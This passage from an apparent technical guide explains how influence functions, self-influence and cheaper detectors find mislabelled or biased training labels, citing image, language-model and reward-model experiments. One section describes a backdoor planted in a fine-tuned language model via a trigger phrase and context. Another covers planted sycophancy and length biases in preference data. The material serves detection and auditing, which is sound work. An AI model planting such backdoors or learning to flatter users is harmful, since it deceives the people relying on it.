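The best choice also depends on how many labels the auditor can check. With gradient similarity and the target logit, 99.5% of the top 1% of images had wrong labels, but only 39% of the top 10% did. That ranking would suit an auditor who wants a few near-certain cases, but it would be a poor guide for cleaning the whole dataset. TracIn with the loss did no better than guessing over the whole list (AUROC 0.501), yet more than half of the images in its top 10% had wrong labels.

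The accuracy changes are less reliable than the detection figures because they come from only three retraining runs each. Removing a random 1% of the images lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, more than removing a random 10% did, which is hard to explain except as noise. The gain for TracIn with the logit varied little between runs (3.2 ± 0.2), but the gain for gradient similarity with the loss (0.6 ± 1.2) could easily be zero.

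Not all of the best combinations stay best under other conditions. TracIn worked best with the target logit at every noise level from 5% to 40% and on all four classifiers that Li and colleagues tried. LiSSA did best with the hard margin at 20% noise, but at 5% it did best with the loss, with an AUPRC of 0.289 against 0.128 for the margin. The share of bad labels in a real dataset may well be closer to 5% than to 20%. An auditor can test the combinations by planting known wrong labels in a copy of the data, retraining, and checking which combination finds them.

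### Matching the measure to the fault

The choice matters even more with language models, because one response can be wrong in several ways. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions, each with an explanation followed by an answer. They changed the answer in 500 records and replaced the explanation in another 500 with one from a different question. In one altered record, the explanation gives the length of a car key as about 2 inches, but the answer is "2 feet".

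They then looked for each kind of error with four gradient methods and several behaviour measures. For the wrong answers, the logit or margin of the answer token gave an AUPRC between 0.64 and 0.94, while the loss on the explanation gave 0.11 to 0.13, barely above the 0.10 expected from guessing. The order reversed for the wrong explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. The loss on the whole response worked poorly for wrong answers, probably because it averages over all the tokens, and the answer is only one. Two other language models, from Google and Meta, showed the same reversal.

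The test questions also have to reproduce the fault. In another experiment, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a certain phrase appears. In 500 training records, the phrase appeared in one type of context, the activating context, with a wrong answer. Another 500 records had the phrase in a harmless context with the right answer. After training, the model gave the wrong answer to 81% of the questions that had both the phrase and the activating context.

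TracIn found the harmful records with an AUPRC of 0.872 when it used the logit of the wrong answer as the behaviour measure, compared with 0.481 when it used the loss on the whole response. Removing the top 500 records and retraining cut the attack's success rate to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% achieved by removing all the harmful records directly. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed little. This is strong evidence that the top-ranked records had caused the fault.

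The AUPRC fell to 0.308 when the test questions lacked the trigger phrase, and to 0.061 when they contained it but the measure was the logit of the *right* answer. The lowest possible value with 10% harmful records is about 0.052, so the second ranking had put nearly all the harmful records at the bottom, and an auditor would have found them by reversing it. Leaving out the trigger is the more serious mistake, because the ranking then lacks much of the information about which records are harmful.

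For the reward model that favours flattery, the test prompts should therefore contain what sets the flattery off, such as a user who states a mistaken belief. The measure should be the difference between two scores:

B = r(accurate answer) − r(flattering answer)

The score of the flattering answer alone is a less suitable measure. The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers to a prompt, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the loss. A label could therefore raise the flattering answer's score by raising the score of every answer.

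With B defined this way, a label that supports the flattery has a positive influence score, because removing it would increase the accurate answer's lead.

### Measures built from concepts inside the model

Some faults are hard to reduce to a pair of answers. A chatbot might flatter users in a thousand different wordings, and the loss on any one flattering reply depends on its topic and vocabulary as well as on the flattery. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, address this by measuring the trait inside the model. They take a vector v that represents the trait, such as a direction in the model's internal activations that separates sycophantic replies from others, and define the behaviour measure as

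B = v · a(x)

where a(x) is the model's activation at a chosen layer when it processes the text x. The rest of the influence formula stays the same, including the curvature.

In one example from Kowal and colleagues, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The researchers grouped the training data by topic and measured each topic's influence. When they used the ordinary loss, the most influential topics included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. When they used a vector for "evil", the most influential topics included historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of the influence came from the harmful half of the data.

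To test this more systematically, they fine-tuned two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four datasets that were each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They ranked the training examples by their effect on evil or sycophantic behaviour, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained, and had an AI judge rate the new model. Concept Influence reduced the unwanted trait more reliably than loss-based influence functions across the datasets and both traits.

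It takes about as long to compute as an ordinary influence function, roughly 20 minutes for 1,000 examples. A faster alternative, which took 57 seconds, skips the gradients and takes the dot product of v with each training example's own activation. This worked well when the harmful data resembled the behaviour under test, as extreme opinions resemble evil replies. It sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, because a wrong sum does not resemble an evil reply, even if training on many wrong sums makes the model behave worse.

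Loss-based scores worked better on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues ranked a public collection of human-written conversations by safety and trained a model on only the safest part. When they kept very small fractions of the data, Concept Influence did slightly worse than the loss, though within the margin of error. It did better than the loss once they kept more than 10%. The dot product, which takes little compute, beat both. With 5% of the data, it matched the full dataset's score for following instructions and reduced the evil score from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100.

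A concept measure is therefore most useful when the trait is broad, the replies are long, and no single token or pair of scores captures the fault. It is less useful for a reward model, where the fault is the difference in scores itself. It could even mislead there, because a reward model has to detect flattery to penalise it, so a label could strengthen the model's internal representation of flattery while making its scores more accurate. Kowal and colleagues compared their measure with the loss but not with answer margins, and they tested models that write text rather than reward models.

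### What errors in the trusted set do

*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) states the usual reasoning behind these scores: correct training labels reduce the loss on a clean trusted set, and wrong ones increase it. But trusted sets often contain wrong labels themselves. According to *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025), even well-established benchmark datasets typically have errors in at least 5% of their labels.

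Suppose each trusted pair has a right answer and a wrong one, and let m be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. The model then gives the wrong answer a probability s = σ(−m). If the trusted label is correct, the log loss is −log(1 − s), and its gradient with respect to m is −s, so a training label that increases m reduces the loss, as it should. If the trusted label is wrong, the loss is −log s and the gradient is 1 − s. When a fraction e of the trusted labels are wrong at random, the expected gradient is

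(1 − e)(−s) + e(1 − s) = e − s

The gradient's sign reverses whenever s is less than e. For example, if one trusted label in ten is wrong (e = 0.10) and the model gives the right answer a probability of 95% (s = 0.05), the gradient should be −0.05 but comes out as +0.05. Training labels that helped the model then look harmful by the same amount, and vice versa.

A tenth of the labels can outweigh the rest because the log loss gives most weight to the examples the model seems to get wrong. Each correct label here has a weight of 0.05 and each wrong one 0.95. In a set of 100 pairs, the 10 wrong labels contribute 9.5 in one direction and the 90 correct ones contribute 4.5 in the other.

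The gradient keeps the right sign on pairs where the model is less confident. At s = 0.40, 10% errors only weaken it from −0.40 to −0.30. But the average gradient over a mixed set can reverse. If 90 pairs have s = 0.05 and 10 have s = 0.40, the average s is 0.085, and 10% errors change the average gradient from −0.085 to +0.015. This assumes that the training label changes m by the same amount on every pair. The better the model fits the trusted examples, the fewer errors it takes to reverse the scores.

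The margin m behaves much better. Its gradient is 1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one, so the expected value is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

With 10% errors, the scores shrink to 80% of their true size and, on average, keep their order. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves more generally that a measure puts models in the same order with and without random label flips only if its values for the two possible labels always add up to a constant. Among convex losses, only straight-line functions of the model's score, like the margin, meet this condition. The paper is about training classifiers, but its result applies directly to influence scores because an influence score also compares two models.

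The margin rises as much when a right answer becomes more certain as when a wrong one is corrected, so a few labels that exaggerate easy cases can dominate the ranking. The probability that the model gives to the labelled answer is a good alternative. The probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, so this measure satisfies van Rooyen and colleagues' condition, and it changes most on pairs where the model is undecided. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that accuracy also remains reliable on a noisy validation set when errors depend only on the true class, under certain conditions. Accuracy has no useful gradient, so an auditor can use it to compare retrained models but not to compute influence scores.

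None of these measures can correct for a bias that the trusted labellers share. If they prefer the flattering answer on 60% of the prompts that matter, e = 0.6 and the margin's factor is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The negative factor reverses the ranking, so the audit would flag for removal the labels that favoured the less flattering answer.

*LiLAW* (2025) is weak evidence that an audit can tolerate errors in its validation set. It tested a method that uses a validation set to learn how much weight to give easy and hard training examples. The method improved accuracy by 0.67 percentage points when every validation label was correct, and by 0.59 when 90% of them were wrong. Since the gain barely changed, the method probably makes little use of those labels, whereas the ranking in an audit depends on them.

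Errors in the inputs have a different effect. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (Shen, Yang and Liu, 2026) studied Shapley values, which average an example's contribution to performance over many subsets of the training data, for a nearest-neighbour classifier. The validation labels were kept correct, but random noise was added to the features, as an organisation might do to protect privacy. The values shrank towards zero, and fewer were positive. An auditor who has disguised the prompts in a trusted set should therefore not reuse a cut-off from an earlier audit with the original prompts.

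### Building the trusted set

The people who label the trusted examples should come from outside the group under investigation. If an annotator has labelled both training pairs and trusted pairs, their training labels will tend to look helpful, because the trusted labels reflect the same habits. The same problem arises when the trusted pairs were labelled by someone the annotator may be working with, or by a colleague who learned the task from the same faulty guideline. An auditor who must reuse existing labels can build a separate measure for each suspect, leaving out every trusted pair labelled by the suspect or a possible associate. AI judges are a poor substitute for outside labellers in a flattery audit, because they often choose the flattering answer.

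It's best to choose questions whose answers people can look up, because the labels then depend less on taste. Two people can label each pair separately, without seeing the model's scores, and a third can settle disagreements. Rechecking a random sample of the labels helps estimate the error rate. If 300 sampled labels contain no errors, the rate is very probably below 1%. The trusted pairs should stay out of the training data, because a model that has fitted a pair gives a misleading picture of how other labels affect its behaviour on that pair. The labels also need to follow the current guidelines, or annotators will be penalised for following updated rules.

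Some auditors use only the examples that the model gets wrong. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), for instance, computes scores with respect to misclassified test images. This focuses the audit on the model's failures, but it also selects examples whose trusted labels are wrong. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 examples and 10% of the trusted labels are wrong at random. The model will seem to be wrong on 140 examples, and in 95 of these the label is at fault. Rereading those 140 examples would be a quick way to clean the set, since it would uncover 95 of the 100 bad labels. It would miss the errors that the model shares, which are the most important ones in a flattery audit.

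The set should contrast the fault with correct behaviour and keep everything else as similar as possible. Sindlinger and colleagues use pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and subtract a training example's influence on the wrong sentence from its influence on the right one. This largely cancels out the influence on whatever the two sentences have in common. For flattery, each pair should be two answers with the same length, tone and level of detail that differ only in whether they go along with the user's mistake. If the flattering answers are also longer, the audit will find annotators who like long answers.

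The trusted set also needs prompts where the user is right and the model should agree. Without them, the ranking would favour labels that taught the model to contradict people. A random sample may contain too few of the rarer cases. In Waterbirds, an image dataset that researchers use to study misleading cues, most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem when labels are wrong at random by drawing equal numbers of typical and untypical images from each class.

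There is no fixed rule for how many examples to use. Li and colleagues used 5,000 trusted photographs for their image tests and 500 records for the wrong answers and explanations. Kowal and colleagues found little difference between using one test reply and five, although they had picked the replies that showed the trait most strongly. When Jo and colleagues cut their reference set from 599 images to about 60, accuracy on the worst-performing group fell from 90.9% to 89.8%. But their method weights training images by how closely they resemble the reference images, and an influence score may need more examples.

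An auditor can test whether a trusted set is large enough by splitting it in half at random and ranking the training labels with each half. If the same labels rank highest with both halves, more examples would add little. If the rankings differ, the auditor needs a larger set. Random error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times as many.

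## Finding mislabelled examples and telling them from rare ones

A trusted set takes time to build, and it helps find only the wrong labels that affect the behaviour under test. An auditor can look for wrong labels of any kind using self-influence, which estimates how much higher the model's loss on a training example would be if it had never trained on that example.

### Ranking labels by self-influence

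The auditor trains a model on the existing labels, computes the self-influence of every example, and sorts the examples from highest to lowest. People then read the list from the top and correct wrong labels, stopping when they run out of time or when errors become scarce. Finally, the auditor retrains the model on the corrected data.

The formula is the usual one, with the example's own loss as the behaviour measure:

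self-influence of z = (1/n) ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In the earlier example with the labels 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, the model predicts 0.8. The gradient is 0.8 for the 0 and −0.2 for each 1, so the self-influence is 0.128 for the 0 and 0.008 for each 1. The 0 scores higher because removing it leaves no other example with its label, while removing a 1 leaves three. A wrong label also tends to score high, because most similar examples have a different label.

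Koh and Liang introduced this ranking with an experiment on spam. They took 4,147 training emails from the Enron collection, flipped the labels of a random 10%, and trained a logistic regression on the words in each email. They simulated a person who checks the emails in a given order and corrects every flipped label. For the same number of checks, checking by self-influence found more flipped labels than checking by training loss or at random, and accuracy on 1,035 test emails recovered faster. The result held over 40 repeats with different flips. It was a favourable test, though, because the model was convex and the errors were random.

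Zhu and Cangelosi looked for naturally occurring label errors in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They ranked the labels, inspected the top 20 and judged 16 to be wrong or ambiguous, including a "3" that looks more like an 8. They did not count wrong and ambiguous labels separately, so the number of outright errors is unclear.

### Networks that have memorised their labels

The ranking works less well on larger networks. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and trained two classifiers on them. Self-influence from gradient similarity had an AUROC of 0.54 on ResNet-18, barely better than guessing, and 0.71 on ViT-B/16. TRAK, which takes curvature into account, reached 0.60 and 0.80. Learning how much weight to give each group of parameters raised TRAK's results to 0.68 and 0.83.

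Memorisation is one likely cause. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, which consists of CIFAR-10 photographs labelled by human annotators. In this version, 40% of the labels are wrong. They trained the classifier until it reproduced about 99% of the wrong labels, then ranked the training images by self-influence. The ranking separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.747, slightly below the 0.757 for training loss.

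They also show why the signal fades. For the usual classification loss, an example's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. Self-influence contains the gradient twice, so it is proportional to (1 − p)². If training raises the probability of a wrong label from 0.10 to 0.99, this factor falls from 0.81 to 0.0001, and the example now looks like one the model learned easily. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) points out that if the model fits an example perfectly, the influence function gives it no influence on anything.

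Li and colleagues computed self-influence without the curvature matrix H, so their figure of 0.747 may understate how well the full formula performs. But the full formula contains the same factor and has the same problem.

Networks usually learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise exceptions, so checkpoints saved early in training help a great deal. Li and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.747 to 0.934 by using TracIn to add up self-influence over five checkpoints. An auditor without early checkpoints can train a new model on the same data and stop after a few passes. The new model need not behave exactly like the original, because the wrong labels are in the data.

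The problem was worse for text. In nine tests on language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and about 40% of labels wrong, self-influence and the other standard scores from the final model had average AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.58, while TracIn averaged 0.76. Since reward models are usually adapted language models, an auditor should check for memorisation before relying on self-influence. If a model reproduces nearly all its training labels even though some are known to be wrong, it has memorised the errors.

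### Correct examples that look wrong

Self-influence can also be high for a correct label on an unusual example. For logistic regression, the formula that Koh and Liang derive splits it into two factors:

self-influence = (1/n) × s² × (xᵀH⁻¹x)

Here s is the probability that the model gives to the other label, and xᵀH⁻¹x measures how unusual the input x is relative to the rest of the data. An ordinary email with a wrong label might have s = 0.95 and an unusualness of 2, while a strange email with a correct label might have s = 0.30 and an unusualness of 20. The product s²·xᵀH⁻¹x is about 1.8 for both, so ranking by it cannot separate them. The score for a preference pair factors the same way, with s as the probability that the model gives to the rejected answer.

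Rare examples can have very large effects. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, using records of about 20,000 patients, only four of them young children. When the model made a prediction for another child, each of those four had 30 to 40 times as much influence on it as the next most influential patient.

A search for mislabelled medical images can also turn up unusual ones. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* lists the ten training images that most harmed the model's prediction on a misclassified test image. All ten had flipped labels for handwritten digits, but only three did for chest X-rays. The other seven included scans with odd patterns or artefacts.

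Research on memorisation explains why deleting the examples at the top of the list is dangerous. The standard memorisation score, which *APEX* (2026) attributes to Feldman and Zhang, compares a model's predictions on an example when the training set includes it and when it does not. Self-influence estimates much the same thing. Unusual examples often have high memorisation scores, and some of these examples are valid while others are noisy.

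A model may have to memorise rare, correctly labelled examples to handle rare cases. In an experiment in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a classifier that was prevented from memorising failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) prove that memorising rare features can help a linear model handle combinations of them that never occurred in training.

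Other detectors have the same weakness. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, built a toy dataset in which one class made up 90% of the examples and each class had five wrong labels. The ten examples their detector rated most likely to be mislabelled were all from the smaller class. After they calibrated the model, adjusting its confidence to match how often it is right, the detector flagged examples from both classes. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) compared many detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets. Filtering usually reduced the minority class's share of the data. Removing the same fraction from every class did not reliably produce a better model.

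Telling rare examples from mislabelled ones also matters when judging annotators. An annotator who handles legal questions in Welsh, for example, may have many high-scoring labels only because few other examples resemble the ones they label.

### Evidence that separates wrong from rare

Models often learn both rare and mislabelled examples late, so how quickly a model learns an example is a weak clue to which kind it is. How quickly the model forgets the example is more useful. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) split the training data randomly into two halves. They train a model on the first half until it reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, and then continue training on the second half alone. For each example in the first half, they record when the model stops predicting the label given in the data.

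The model forgets mislabelled examples quickly because the second half contains many similar examples with the right label, and training on those reverses the wrong label it memorised. A rare example has few counterparts in the second half, so training there does little to change the model's answer, and the model forgets the example slowly. The model generally does not forget examples that are hard but not rare.

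On CIFAR-10 with 10% random errors, forgetting time had an AUROC of 0.94, while measures from the first round of training ranged from 0.58 to 0.90. Maini and colleagues also built a dataset whose categories contained subgroups of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. The model learned the smaller subgroups later, but subgroup size had little to do with how quickly it forgot them. An example that the model learns late is therefore probably mislabelled if the model forgets it quickly, and probably rare if the model forgets it slowly. The auditor can score the second half of the data by repeating the process with the halves swapped.

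The test fails when correct examples contradict a shortcut the model has learned. In a dataset of horses and aeroplanes, the images the model forgot earliest included horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds. Their labels were correct, but the model relied on the background.

Data augmentation offers another check, according to *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*. The auditor also trains the model on slightly altered copies of the training examples, such as cropped photographs. This should make the model more confident about examples that are merely rare, but not about those with noisy labels.

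A third approach tests whether a different label would fit better. Li and colleagues propose a label-swap test that works on a model that has already memorised its labels. The test divides the size of each entry in an example's gradient by the total of those sizes, which removes the shrinking factor 1 − p and leaves a pattern across the parameters. It averages these patterns for each class and finds the other class that the example most resembles. It then recomputes the gradient with that class as the label, and flags the original label if the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fitted the old class.

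On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, the label-swap test found 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. It also didn't flag most examples that were difficult but correctly labelled, flagging only 1.0% of a clean 100-class dataset. It was much weaker on classes that are easy to confuse. Among human errors in the 100-class data, it found 54% of those between broad categories but only 28% of those within one, such as mistaking one kind of tree for another.

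The label-swap test does not work on preference pairs. Swapping the preferred answer reverses the gradient's sign and changes its size, and the test discards both sign and size. The pairs also have no classes to compare, since "first answer" and "second answer" are only positions.

For preference data, the best way to tell a mislabelled example from a rare one is to have several people who know the subject relabel it without seeing the original label. If they all reject the original label, it is probably wrong. If they all confirm it, the example is probably rare and should stay in the dataset. If they disagree with one another, the example is ambiguous, and the auditor should not count the label heavily against the annotator.

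Many labelling errors arise because the example is ambiguous. Li and colleagues also used CIFAR-10H, in which many people labelled each photograph, and drew one person's label at random for each. About 5% of these labels were wrong. Of the wrong labels, 62% were on photographs where fewer than 90% of people had chosen the true class, compared with 10% of the correct labels.

### Errors that support one another

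Self-influence relies on wrong labels being isolated, so it becomes less reliable as their number grows. If two of the five labels in the earlier example are wrong, the prediction falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and each wrong label scores only 2.25 times as high as each right one, down from 16 times. If three are wrong, the prediction is 0.4 and the right labels score higher. This happens because the formula uses the trained model, whose predictions the wrong labels have already shifted.

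Noise also makes influence scores predict the results of retraining less accurately. Yang and colleagues tested this with a linear regression on 100 training examples, which meets the formula's assumptions. They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score, on which a perfect method scores 1. The table shows the effect of increasing the standard deviation of the training-label noise tenfold while leaving the test noise unchanged.

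| Method | Low training noise | High training noise |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.856 | 0.634 |
| TracIn | 0.815 | 0.607 |
| Integrated Influence | 0.859 | 0.744 |

Integrated Influence, the paper's own method, changes the labels gradually from a baseline set to the real ones and adds up the influence along the way, so it depends less on a straight-line approximation at the final model. Its smaller fall suggests that the approximation is part of the problem, because removing noisy labels moves the model further. The noise here was random variation in numerical targets, and flipped labels may have a different effect.

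A method that predicts the results of retraining badly can still find mislabelled examples. On MNIST, the same team's influence function had a linear datamodeling score of only 0.10. In a separate test on 1,000 digits with 10% of the labels flipped, it detected the flipped labels with an AUROC of 0.869. Ranking isolated errors by self-influence is evidently easier than predicting how each example affects other predictions.

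Class-dependent errors are harder to find because they resemble one another, so each mislabelled example in effect supports the wrong labels of the others. In tests by Li and colleagues, TracIn had an AUROC of 0.985 when 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong at random. The AUROC fell to 0.909 when the share of wrong labels was the same but all the mislabelled examples in each affected class had the label of one similar class. With 100 classes and 40% of the labels wrong in this way, it was 0.709.

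Content-dependent errors can also form a pattern that the model learns. Chibane and colleagues describe datasets labelled by simple rules, such as counting any film review with the word "pleasant" as positive. A model trained on such labels may learn the rule, and will then have a low loss on the reviews that the rule gets wrong. In the benchmark on 19 datasets, filtering usually helped less with rule-based errors than with random ones, and a detector's success on one kind was a poor predictor of its success on the other. An auditor who plants errors to compare methods should therefore make them similar to the suspected ones.

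A shared preference for flattery creates the same difficulty. Suppose the reward model gives the flattering answer a probability of 90% on one type of prompt. A label that favours flattery then has s = 0.1, and a correct label that favours accuracy has s = 0.9. If the pairs are otherwise alike, the correct label has 81 times the self-influence, so an auditor following the ranking would investigate the careful annotators. Annotators who coordinate their wrong labels could produce the same result. Self-influence is therefore suited to finding isolated mistakes, and finding a shared bias requires a trusted set.

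### When influence is worth its cost

Several cheaper detectors look for wrong labels without estimating influence. Training loss needs only the probability that the model gives to each label. Confident learning trains several models on different parts of the data, so that each example gets a prediction from a model that has not seen it, and flags labels to which that model gives a low probability. The area under the margin averages the following over the course of training:

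score of the given label − highest score of any other label

A low or negative average suggests an error.

Li and colleagues compared most of these methods on the same images. The table gives the AUROC for finding wrong labels, with the approximate share of wrong labels in brackets.

| Method | Human errors (9%) | Human errors (40%) | Random errors (20%) | Random errors (60%) | Human errors, 100 classes (40%) |
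|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-influence, final model | 0.881 | 0.747 | 0.912 | 0.734 | 0.797 |
| Training loss, final model | 0.880 | 0.757 | 0.929 | 0.757 | 0.799 |
| Label-swap test, final model | 0.958 | 0.965 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.912 |
| TracIn, five checkpoints | 0.987 | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.920 |
| Confident learning, four extra models | 0.989 | 0.967 | 0.998 | 0.984 | 0.925 |
| Training loss after two passes | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.932 |

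The training loss after two passes through the data beat TracIn and confident learning in every column and needs far less computation than either. These classifiers had already been trained on other photographs, which helps them learn the right patterns quickly. Stopping early does not always work, however. On a set of food photographs with labels from the web, the classifier had learned only about two-thirds of its training labels after two passes, and more than half of the labels that the label-swap test flagged at that point were correct.

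The comparison leaves out the area under the margin, which the 19-dataset benchmark tested alongside self-influence, TracIn, training loss and confident learning. No method was clearly best. The benchmark used linear models and decision trees, so its results may not apply to large networks. It also found that choosing the cut-off with noisy validation labels gave no improvement over using all the data, because the procedure usually removed nothing. An auditor who wants to delete labels automatically therefore still needs some labels that have been checked.

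Better detection can greatly improve the retrained model. On the version of CIFAR-10N with 40% wrong labels, removing the labels that the label-swap test flagged raised test accuracy from 72.1% to 89.1%, while removing the same number at random raised it only to 73.0%. Across 11 noisy datasets, average accuracy was 90.2% after filtering with the label-swap test, 90.3% with confident learning and 85.8% with the final model's loss. Confident learning took about 23 minutes of extra training on the CIFAR data, and the label-swap test took 14 seconds for 5,000 images.

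Self-influence can take much more computing time than ordinary influence scores because every training example has its own behaviour measure. With 15,000 pairs, LiSSA would compute H⁻¹∇L(z) 15,000 times, and MAGIC would need the equivalent of at least 45,000 training runs. EK-FAC and TRAK are more practical because they prepare the curvature matrix once and reuse it. Omitting the curvature reduces self-influence to the squared length of the gradient, which is quick to compute but did no better than training loss on the memorised models.

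An auditor who only needs to find wrong labels and can retrain the model should start with the loss from an early checkpoint, then add confident learning if there is time. If only the final model is available, the label-swap test is the best choice for a classifier. Self-influence is worth trying on a small convex model like the one in the Enron experiment, where the formula is reliable and computing H⁻¹ is easy.

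Influence on a trusted set is worth computing when the auditor wants to know which wrong labels caused a particular fault, because the detectors that need less compute don't measure this. Suppose a detector flags 1,938 preference pairs. At two minutes each, reading them all would take about 65 hours. The auditor can instead sort the flagged pairs by their influence on the flattery measure and start with the 200 that contribute most to flattery. Some highly influential pairs that the detector did not flag are also worth reading, since it may miss labels that share a bias.

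## Finding biased labels in human preference data

Min and colleagues ran the main test of whether measuring influence on a trusted set can find a shared bias in human preferences. Their method starts from the preference loss.

### What flipping a preference does to the score

The preference loss given earlier comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. If d is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, the reward model gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(d). The loss L is −log σ(d), and its gradient is

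∇L = −(1 − σ(d)) g, where g = ∇r(preferred) − ∇r(rejected)

Moving the parameters along g increases the preferred answer's margin over the rejected one. The weight 1 − σ(d) is the probability that the model assigns to the rejected answer.

Flipping the label swaps the two answers. This reverses the signs of d and g, so the gradient becomes σ(d) g. If the model gave the original choice a probability of 0.9, the gradient changes from −0.1g to 0.9g. The influence score is linear in this gradient, so it changes sign and becomes nine times as large. For a fixed model, flipping a label multiplies its score by −e^d.

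The influence score estimates the effect of deleting a label. Correcting the label means deleting it and adding its opposite, and the two gradients differ by exactly g. Therefore

effect of flipping = influence score / (1 − σ(d))

Scoring the effect of flipping a label, instead of deleting the example, is useful when a model has memorised its labels. If the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.99, the deletion score shrinks to a hundredth of its full size. Dividing by 0.01, which is one minus that probability, restores it. However, flipping is a bigger change than deleting, so the linear approximation may be less accurate.

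The same weight appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the DPO formula and warns that influence scores treat the trusted set as ground truth.

### Planting a bias and looking for it

Min and colleagues built their reward models on Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta. They trained each model on 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful answer in each pair.

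To plant a length bias, the researchers took 20% of the pairs and made the longer answer the winner wherever it had lost. This flipped 984 labels, or 6.56% of the total. To plant a sycophancy bias, they had two AI models rate every answer's sycophancy from 1 to 5. They then flipped the label wherever the preferred answer was less sycophantic than the rejected one by under 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of the labels.

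The trusted sets came from held-out human labels. One, called Concise, had 2,629 pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer. The other had 171 pairs in which they preferred the less sycophantic one. The behaviour measure was the loss on these pairs.

They computed the scores with DataInf after compressing the gradients. Each gradient was 160 MB, so storing 100,000 of them would need 15.6 TB. The compression shuffles the 42 million entries in a fixed order, multiplies each by a random +1 or −1, and adds them up in 65,536 bins. The random signs make the products of unrelated entries cancel on average, so the dot products stay roughly the same. A compressed gradient takes 256 KB. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and scoring another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for ordinary DataInf. Detection was about equally accurate with and without compression.

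| Detector | Length: AUROC | Length: AUPRC | Sycophancy: AUROC | Sycophancy: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the trusted set | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Model's uncertainty (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance from trusted pairs | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Distance from nearest trusted pairs | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |
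| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.066 | 0.500 | 0.042 |

Influence was clearly the best of these detectors for both biases. The comparison did not include the loss from an early checkpoint, which was the best low-compute detector in the tests on photographs.

### What an AUROC of 0.80 means for an inspector

In the length experiment, 984 labels are biased and 14,016 are sound. If we assume, for illustration, that both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.80 means that their averages are 1.19 standard deviations apart. An inspector who reads every pair scoring above the biased group's average would then catch half of the biased labels, but would also read 11.7% of the sound ones.

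| Share of biased labels caught | Biased labels flagged | Sound labels flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 197 | about 300 | 40% |
| 50% | 492 | about 1,640 | 23% |
| 80% | 787 | about 5,100 | 13% |

Real scores may not follow normal curves, but the illustration is close to the only result available to check it against. When Min and colleagues set the threshold to catch 80% of the biased labels, they also flagged 34% of the sound ones, or about 4,700.

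The ranking still saves a lot of reading. The inspector would read about 2,130 pairs to find 492 biased labels, compared with 7,500 if they read pairs at random, but three in four of the flagged pairs would be false positives.

Sycophancy was much harder to detect. The biased labels made up 4% of the total, and catching 80% of them meant also flagging 51% of the sound labels, so only about 6% of the flagged labels would actually be biased.

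### How the trusted set steers the result

Min and colleagues repeated the length test with a trusted set of pairs in which the longer answer had won. The AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, about as far below the chance level of 0.5 as it had been above it. Whether a label looked harmful therefore depended mainly on whether the trusted pairs favoured longer or shorter answers.

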